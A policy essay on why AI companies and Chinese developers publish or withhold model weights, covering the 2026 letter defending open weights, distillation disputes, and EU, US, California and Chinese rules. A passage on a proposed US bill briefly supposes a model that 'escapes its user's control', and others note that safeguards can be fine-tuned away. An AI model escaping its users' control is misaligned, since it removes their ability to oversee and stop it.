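OpenAI and Meta both published weights in their early years, later kept their best models closed, and have since partly returned to open release. Several Chinese developers moved towards open release in 2025 and now attach more conditions to it. Anthropic has never published a flagship model. Companies usually justify these decisions by citing safety or the public good, but nearly all of them also have money at stake. A company acting mainly on safety would withhold models that seem dangerous and publish the rest, while one acting mainly on commercial grounds would publish when it is behind or earns its income elsewhere, and withhold whatever it can sell.

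At first, developers lost almost nothing by publishing their models' weights, because the models could do little harm and earned little money. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, came with open weights in 2012, and so did OpenAI's first language model, GPT-1, in June 2018.

### OpenAI

OpenAI departed from this practice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. It published the smallest of four versions and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because of "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news and spam. It published the two middle versions in May and August. OpenAI published the largest on 5 November and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then two graduate students from Brown University had trained and published their own copy, using about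 $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Safety concerns are a good explanation for OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2. OpenAI was not selling the model, and it published it after looking for misuse for nine months and finding little.

But OpenAI itself changed during those nine months. It had been a non-profit until March 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 only as a hosted service. It said that selling access would pay for its research, that few outsiders could run such a large model, and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it kept the weights. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, gave both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for withholding even the model's size. From then on, keeping a model closed served both commercial and safety aims, so it is hard to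 tell from that decision which mattered more.

OpenAI later decided to publish weights again. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a Reddit Q&A that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the highest priority. In July he postponed the planned open-weight model for more safety tests, noting that weights cannot be recalled once they are released.

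OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use, including commercial. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and their reasoning came close to that of o4-mini, one of its hosted models, according to State of AI, a publication that tracks the industry.

The competitive situation had changed more than the safety problem. DeepSeek had won worldwide attention by releasing the weights of a strong model, while nobody had found a way to keep safeguards working after publication. Safety still shaped how OpenAI released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues described how the company built and tested a deliberately dangerous version before deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI also released nothing that would have hurt its main business. It launched GPT-5 two days later as a hosted model, and when Reflection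 AI compared open-weight models fifteen months after that, it still used gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI's entry.

### Meta

In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone later leaked it. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, a condition that affected only its largest rivals.

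Mark Zuckerberg made his fullest case for this policy in July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1 405B. He called open-source AI "the world's best shot" at spreading economic opportunity and security, a line the blog Intelligibberish later quoted against him. He also gave commercial reasons. Meta relies on advertising revenue, and "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", he wrote. He did not want Meta to depend on another company's closed AI the way its apps depended on Apple's phones, and he expected outside developers to improve a model they could use freely. A few months earlier, he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed so much that release became irresponsible.

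He returned to that reservation on 30 July 2025 in a short essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He gave investors a different reason the same day, saying that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use and that publishing those might mainly help competitors.

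Meta was then trying to catch up. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers that spring, and Zuckerberg was assembling an expensive new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (April 2026) reported that the unit's first model, Muse Spark, was proprietary. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include open models.

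The first of those, Muse Glimmer, came on 10 August 2026. It is a small model that can run on a personal computer with a single graphics card, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Meta published it under Apache 2.0 and promised to also publish the weights of a much stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2.

Meta kept that promise just over nine weeks later, on 15 October. It renamed the model, but PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the same one. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Less than seven weeks after the release, Amazon's Ergo overtook it as the most capable US open-weight model on the index that Raschka uses. The licence is tighter than Glimmer's. Many developers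 can use the model for free, but "limited commercial terms" apply.

Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory, though Kimi K3 is too large to fit. The ability to run a model of this class on desktop computers weakens the argument that only well-resourced actors could misuse large open-weight models.

Safety concerns do not explain Meta's changes of course very well. Zuckerberg urged caution in 2025, but a year later Meta published a far more capable model without announcing any new way to stop users from removing its safeguards. Meta did give Muse Spark Open extra safety training, and it reported that the model met the release thresholds in its own risk framework. Muse Glimmer also refused more of SecureBio's dangerous prompts than any other model in Reflection AI's comparison. But users can train a model to stop refusing, and Meta published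 the weights before its full evaluation report.

Market conditions fit the timing better. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta had gone proprietary to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, then noticed that the cost of running AI had surged and that businesses wanted control over their models. Meta had fewer paying AI customers to lose than those two rivals, and releasing open weights was a way to win developers its closed models had not attracted.

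### Google, Mistral, Amazon and xAI

Google keeps its flagship Gemini models closed, but since February 2024 it has published Gemma, a family of smaller open-weight models that attracts developers.

In May 2024 Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, in *Nature* without publishing its code or weights. Many scientists protested, and in November the company published the code and offered the weights to academics who applied, for non-commercial use only. It had consulted biosecurity specialists, and vetted access makes sense for a biological design tool. But the ban on commercial use mainly protects Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs.

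Mistral, a French start-up, became known in September 2023 for publishing a small model, Mistral 7B, under Apache 2.0. It became less open once it had something more valuable to sell. In February 2024 it released Mistral Large without publishing the weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day. It published the weights of Mistral Large 2 that July, free for research, but businesses had to pay to use them. Then strong free models from China arrived, and in December 2025 Mistral published Large 3 under Apache 2.0. Mistral Large 4 is also open-weight.

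Amazon launched its Nova models in December 2024 as a hosted service and did not publish the weights of a leading general model until Ergo, two years later. It can be relaxed about open weights because it rents out the servers people run them on. Meta's announcement lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies through which customers can download Muse Spark Open. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so it earns money from closed models too.

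Elon Musk's company xAI published Grok-1 in March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. It published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Grok 4 was already the company's best model. The licence forbids using Grok 2.5 to train other models. A company gives up little by releasing an outdated model, and doing so adds less risk than releasing a new one.

Some investors now see open release as a business in itself. According to State of AI, Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025, partly from the chip company Nvidia, and presented itself as a Western alternative to DeepSeek.

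### Why Chinese developers publish

The Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.AI, kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek published R1. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote the company's product director, Li Zixuan, explaining why. He said a company can become famous by publishing its weights and still earn something from its hosted service: "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it". He also thought a Chinese company had to publish to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API", the interface for sending requests to a hosted model. A customer that runs the weights on its own servers does not have to send its data to China.

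In a July 2024 interview, before DeepSeek was famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that closed source gives a company only a temporary advantage and that publishing attracts talented people. DeepSeek has largely acted on this view. It published R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and explicitly permitted other developers to distil it.

A shortage of chips makes publishing even more attractive. According to Cheung and Wang, Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of the computing power of the United States. A start-up without enough chips can't serve millions of customers, but once it publishes the weights, hosting companies elsewhere can do so instead. Publication also helps Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to a leading model. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Alibaba's cloud business and a computing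 platform built on Huawei chips could run Kimi K3 soon after Moonshot published it.

The Chinese state has its own reasons to encourage open release. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the policy with the worldwide expansion of Huawei's telecoms equipment. She writes that China gives the weights away, sells the technology around them and profits from the dependence that follows. That may describe Beijing's hopes better than the companies' achievements. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) found in December 2025 that government support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models, but that it was uncertain whether the companies' business strategies would last.

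Their licences show them looking for income:

| Model | Weights | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Published | MIT licence, with distillation allowed |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | Published | Modified MIT licence; very large products must display the model's name |
| Most powerful version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, 2026 | Not published | Hosted access only |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026 | Published | Large hosting businesses must sign a separate agreement |
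| Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, 2026 | Published | Alibaba seeks a share of outside hosting companies' revenue |

The Kimi K3 clause, quoted in Willison (2026), requires companies that sell access to models to reach an agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if their total revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. Interconnected, a technology blog, describes this as a way for Moonshot to use other companies' servers to meet demand and still collect some of the revenue.

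Alibaba has wavered most. It is a large cloud provider, so it has a reason to draw customers to its own servers. Cheung and Wang recount Chinese press reports of a disagreement in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release weights in full and managers who cared more about revenue from hosted access. Webster thinks business reasons best explain why Alibaba then kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed. Alibaba reversed course with Qwen 3.8. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. These differences in openness do not correspond to how dangerous the models are.

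### Are Chinese developers pulling back?

The pressure to publish less has come mainly from Beijing. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS interpreted the proposal as a sign that Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models might be changing.

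As of early December, Chinese developers could still release models openly. The draft simplifies licensing for open-source exports and does not cover technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that, within a week, an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot then published the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November. But public consultation on the draft did not end until 15 November, so these releases are weak evidence about what the final rules will allow.

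As one concession to safety, Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model still matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at hacking in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Perhaps Moonshot removed too little, or perhaps a model that programs well can work out much of hacking without such data. The company may also have cut the data because of Beijing's concerns, since the ministry gave AI systems that write malicious software as one reason for its controls.

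A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that Beijing tolerates open release because few people have the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which does, already has stronger ones. This argument concerns threats from states, so it is less reassuring about a small group that needs a model for only one project. It will also weaken as smaller models catch up.

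### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on 16 July, also forced American companies to take sides. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Axios reported on 20 July that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. The letter defending open weights appeared on 24 July. Willison credits Microsoft with organising it, while Axios credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X, writing that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models".

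PPC Land counts 77 signatories on the first day, 24 July, including OpenAI and Google. But Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that both companies abstained at first and signed over the weekend, and Willison also calls OpenAI a later signer. PPC Land's article came out after that weekend, so its list probably includes companies that signed later.

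On Monday 27 July, Moonshot published the K3 weights, a day ahead of schedule, and Dario Amodei published Anthropic's reply. On 2 August, Willison put the number of signatories to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* at 235. A version from later that month lists more than 270 organisations. They include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and SpaceX (which had taken over xAI in February), but not Anthropic.

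Signing the letter required little of these companies. They asked the government to support open-weight models but did not commit to publishing any, and OpenAI and Google continued to sell closed flagship models. Many signatories also profit from open-weight models regardless of who publishes them. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out servers.

OpenAI and Google had a further reason to sign. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, had accused leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition", and signing was an easy way to answer him. OpenAI may also have been sincere, since signing was consistent with Altman's remark of January 2025 and with the release of gpt-oss. Still, a signature is weaker evidence of a company's position than what the company publishes.

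On 28 July, staff from the leading developers published a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI. It had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. People can favour both open weights and slower frontier development, but the petition shows that a company's signature on the first letter did not represent the views of all its staff.

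### Anthropic's refusal and its three measures

Anthropic's position has changed least. It has never published the weights of a Claude model, and Amodei wrote in a post on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He proposed three measures instead of a ban.

The first is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. Amodei argues that China makes too few advanced chips to build stronger models than the United States unless it also gets American chips. Liang's remarks about computing power support this argument, as does Liang's estimate, reported by Cheung and Wang, that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. But American chip controls began in October 2022, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure when its weights came out. The controls may have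 kept China from taking the lead, but they haven't produced a long release lag.

The second measure is a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The third is mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Amodei thought the industry was close to agreeing on testing. Anthropic has also proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

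All three measures would help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and limits on distillation would slow its cheapest rivals, and testing would be harder for open developers to pass. An unnamed source quoted by Axios on 20 July said that leading AI companies or their allies propose a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months. PPC Land's account of the Axios report does not name the companies, so the claim neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's denial.

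Anthropic's actions give some support to its safety explanation. It withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, which cost it revenue. It helped develop GRAM, a method that could make rivals' open-weight models safer. Amodei also publicly opposed a ban on Chinese models, though it would have helped his company.

Safety concerns do not fully explain why Anthropic keeps its weights closed, though. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", yet Anthropic has not released one. Its Claude models from 2023 are far weaker than many models that anyone can now download, so publishing them would add almost no risk. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but did not promise to publish them. It may want to protect technical secrets or avoid the work of supporting a public release,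 which are business reasons that would apply even if open weights carried no danger.

### The dispute over distillation

The dispute over distillation predates the letter. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train a competing model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

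Amodei's objection is partly strategic. Distillation saves computing power, so it lets Chinese developers get around part of the chip controls. He thinks it can bring them to within a few months of the American frontier, but not ahead of it. This argument applies whether or not a developer later publishes its weights, because his concern is that an authoritarian state backs the operation.

The letter's signatories defend distillation as a standard way to improve and evaluate models. They distinguish it from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, which they would address through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei replied that he had the same measure in mind. The two sides agree in principle that some distillation is legitimate and some is not, but they have not agreed on which kinds are legitimate.

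Zuckerberg would allow much more distillation. He wants to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), and he argues that the United States cannot lead if it restricts this kind of learning. Critics add that Anthropic is poorly placed to complain about others learning from its work, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. The comparison is awkward for Anthropic, but it does not refute the argument that distillation weakens chip controls.

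Enforcement is difficult even when everyone agrees that a rule has been broken. Anthropic bans offending accounts, but it often can identify them only after they have collected a great deal of data, and the operators keep opening new ones under false names. Amodei concludes that no company can solve the problem alone and that governments must deter the operators.

It is still unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, whose models have been at least as influential. Distillation can work with few examples, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of the benefit. If distillation accounts for most of the progress of Chinese models, a crackdown would lengthen the release lag and give defenders more time. If the progress comes mainly from the developers' own research, a crackdown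 would do more to protect American companies' revenue than to slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

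## Which legal restrictions exist, and which have been rejected?

As of early December 2026, no law in the European Union, the United States or China bans companies outright from publishing the weights of a capable general-purpose model. The EU imposes duties on developers of the largest models, California requires such developers to publish safety documents, and China requires companies to register certain AI technologies before exporting them. American officials have vetoed or withdrawn stricter rules, and others are still under discussion.

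A rule can apply when a company trains a model, releases it, hosts it for customers, uses it or trades across a border. Only rules on training and release apply before the weights are public.

| Point of action | Rule or proposal | Who must comply | Trigger | Weakness once weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of very expensive models | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled |
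| Release | EU AI Act (in force) | Developers that offer models in the EU | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, for the strictest duties | A recall order can't reach downloaded copies |
| Release | California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers of frontier models | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | It requires reports but gives no power to withdraw a model |
| Hosting | US order on Fable 5 (June 2026, since lifted) | Anthropic | Access by foreign nationals | There is no single service to switch off |
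| Use | US disclosure plan (under discussion) | American companies | Use of a Chinese model | Companies may not know what their suppliers use |
| Trade | US export rule of January 2025 (withdrawn) | Exporters of closed weights | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | It exempted published weights |
| Trade | China's draft export list (registration already in force) | Chinese exporters | Listed technologies | It leaves out technology that is already public |

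### The European Union's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act binds any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count uploading weights to a public repository as placing a model on the market. The Act's duties for these models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

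Developers must write technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts open models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, describe the model's architecture and use a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer doesn't qualify if the licence forbids commercial use or makes large users seek a separate agreement. Kimi K3's licence makes large users seek such an agreement, so Moonshot probably doesn't qualify, although anyone can download the model.

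Even a fully open licence does not help once a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters a model uses at a time by the number of tokens it trained on, and then by six:

- Meta's Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
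- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama was trained with almost four times the compute set by the EU's threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, used only an estimated third of that amount. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it is not one. But the estimate shows that compute is only a rough measure of ability, and more efficient training will make it rougher.

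Developers of systemic-risk models have four further duties, and publication changes what each one can achieve.

| Duty | Hosted model | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model, including by attacking it | The developer can keep testing and correct what it finds | The developer has to find dangerous faults before release |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Filters, monitoring and account bans all count | The developer can only change the weights, delay release or withhold the model |
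| Track and report serious incidents | The developer has records of use | The developer depends on victims, police and journalists |
| Protect the model from theft | This matters for as long as the model stays secret | There is nothing left to steal |

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories may stop guarding a model's weights once they have published them, and they need not guard a model that is weaker than one already available for download. This is sensible, but it means that one company's release can lower the security required of other signatories.

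The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would end a hosted service, but for an open-weight model it would remove only the official download, and copies already downloaded would remain. The Act therefore protects the public mainly by making developers cautious before release, which works better on a company with European customers and assets than on a Beijing start-up with few of either.

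The Act also does little about people who alter a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training a model to stop refusing requests uses far less. Criminal law would still cover anyone who then used the model to prepare an attack.

A developer can also try to stay outside the Act by excluding Europe from its licence, as Meta did for the multimodal models in its Llama 4 family. This gives European companies a legal reason not to use the models, but it doesn't make the model files harder to copy.

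### Washington's decision to monitor

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the question in October 2023. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to restrict access if the risk grew.

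NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, and its conclusion was reasonable given the evidence in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about hacking that year. But monitoring requires information and someone willing to act on it. Biden's order had also required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. His AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models and called for government evaluation of Chinese ones. CAISI has since tested several Chinese models, so some monitoring has continued. There is still no agreed test result that would trigger a restriction.

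### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

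Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not shut down other people's copies, and legislators limited the bill's shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. But the bill still treated a fine-tuned version as the original developer's model unless the person altering it had spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers would therefore have had to consider what others could cheaply make from their weights. This is the right thing to test, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but no developer knows how to build safeguards that reliably survive fine-tuning, so the bill would have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model.

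Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. His first point has held up fairly well, given how little it costs to restore missing knowledge to a biological design tool. But that point supports covering more models, whereas the law he signed a year later also targets large models and imposes weaker requirements.

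That law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places more duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and, when they deploy a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under the law, deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment.

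Under SB 53, a developer that publishes a risk framework and then ignores it breaks the law. But SB 53 does not let California stop a release, and a developer can comply fully even if its framework permits dangerous releases.

### Bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, but none has become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

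- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. How strictly it treated open weights would depend largely on the regulator's own judgement of when a model is dangerous.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If the regulator applied this to downloads as well as hosted services, it would act at the last moment when a government can still stop a model from spreading.
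- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. For open weights, much would turn on the word "unintended". A model that escapes its user's control seems to fit, while one that obediently helps a poisoner may not.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones in well under a year, so models much stronger than today's could be public before then. Foreign releases would also be a problem for all three proposals, since an American regulator cannot refuse approval to a model that a company in China has already put online.

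### Export controls stop at publication

American export controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Cremean (2026) describes as central to balancing innovation, technological advantage and security. The regulations generally do not cover published technology, such as free downloads, because Congress and the Commerce Department designed them for secrets and goods.

Commerce respected that limit when it first tried to control model weights. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it issued a rule that required licences for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *The open weight paradox* describes the rule's broad exclusion for published weights. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies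 had to comply with most of it.

Under the exclusion, a company would have needed a licence to send a closed model to a single customer in any of many countries, but not to release the same model to everyone. This is easier to defend than it looks, because a licence can keep a closed model from a particular buyer but can't control a file that is already on thousands of computers. Still, the exclusion meant the rule could protect closed weights from foreign rivals without reducing the danger from open ones.

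Congress could in principle extend export controls to publishing model weights. Just Security objects that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse within the United States. The security company Corgea, in *The crypto wars are back*, compares such efforts with the export limits on strong encryption that the US government abandoned in the 1990s. It argues that only the people who least need stopping obey such rules. The comparison is fair about how easily files spread but weaker about the consequences, because encryption mostly protects its users, while some AI abilities mainly threaten other people.

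A court case about encryption also poses a legal obstacle to restricting open weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech. A developer barred from publishing weights would surely cite this ruling. The government could reply that nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code, and that weights matter because of what they do.

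### The order against Fable 5

The strongest American restriction of 2026 applied to closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to Khawam, Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Corgea reports that the order also covered Anthropic employees who were not US citizens.

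Lawyers questioned whether using a hosted model is an export, because the customer receives answers but not the weights. In earlier guidance on cloud computing, Commerce had generally treated running software for a remote customer as a service. The dispute ended before any court ruled on the question. The government lifted the restrictions, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Mythos 5 returned to a smaller group of users.

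The episode shows how much power a government has over a closed model. One letter to one company stopped access everywhere, and the government could later reverse its decision. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the same letter would have shut down Anthropic's service but left every other copy running. The episode also gives people a reason to distrust that power, because the order cut off hospitals and software companies that had done nothing wrong. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, points out that at the time, Anthropic made much the same argument that defenders of open weights made six weeks later.

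### The accusations against Moonshot

In July 2026, American officials made accusations during the eleven days between Moonshot's unveiling of Kimi K3 and the publication of its weights.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had broken US export rules, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's GB300 chips to Chinese companies, but Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired servers containing them and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

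The two accusations call for different remedies. If Moonshot depended on smuggled or rented American chips, tighter chip controls could slow its next model. If it depended on Fable's outputs, American developers would have to block its accounts. Perhaps neither is the main explanation for K3's performance. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who did not think distillation could explain it away. His doubt is more persuasive because his employer had good reason to blame distillation. Kratsios also said only "likely", so it remains uncertain what the chips in Thailand were used for.

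Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren thought on 24 July that the government seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies. Moonshot published the weights three days later, before the government had imposed any penalty.

### What Washington could do about Kimi K3

According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered blacklisting several Chinese AI developers in 2025, and the measures under discussion in July 2026 included procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that downloadable weights could make an outright ban almost impossible to enforce.

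Blacklisting a company means adding it to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American suppliers then need a hard-to-get licence to sell to it. The list mainly restricts what goes to a company and does little to restrict what comes from it, although some news reports treated a listing as a way to cut Americans off from Chinese models. Z.AI was already on the list but still published GLM-5.3, which the US standards agency, NIST, called the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. A listing can still make it harder for a company to train future models.

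The administration was reluctant to use even that tool. In 2025 an interagency committee approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had held off for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

Treasury sanctions would go further and forbid Americans to do business with Moonshot. They would cover hosting agreements and licence fees, but it is less clear whether they would cover free downloads. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service. The court's reason was that part of the service consisted of software that nobody could own, alter or switch off. Published weights resemble that software in some respects, although in many cases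 their developer still holds a copyright or a licence claim.

Rules for hosts would affect more users. Congress could make American cloud companies and download sites liable for offering a banned model. The Commerce Department can already prohibit technology from foreign adversaries, and it used this power in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Rules for hosts would work best against models as large as K3, but they could not bind hosts abroad.

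Procurement rules apply only to the government and its suppliers, and officials do not always know what they have bought. In September 2026, Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

By late November the administration had settled on milder measures. There had been no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou, and AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported on 20 November that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. Three things had changed:

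- In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory, on which the House committees drew in their investigation of Chinese models.
- In November the administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported. Renting such chips abroad is one way around a ban on buying them.
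- The Treasury and Kratsios's office discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

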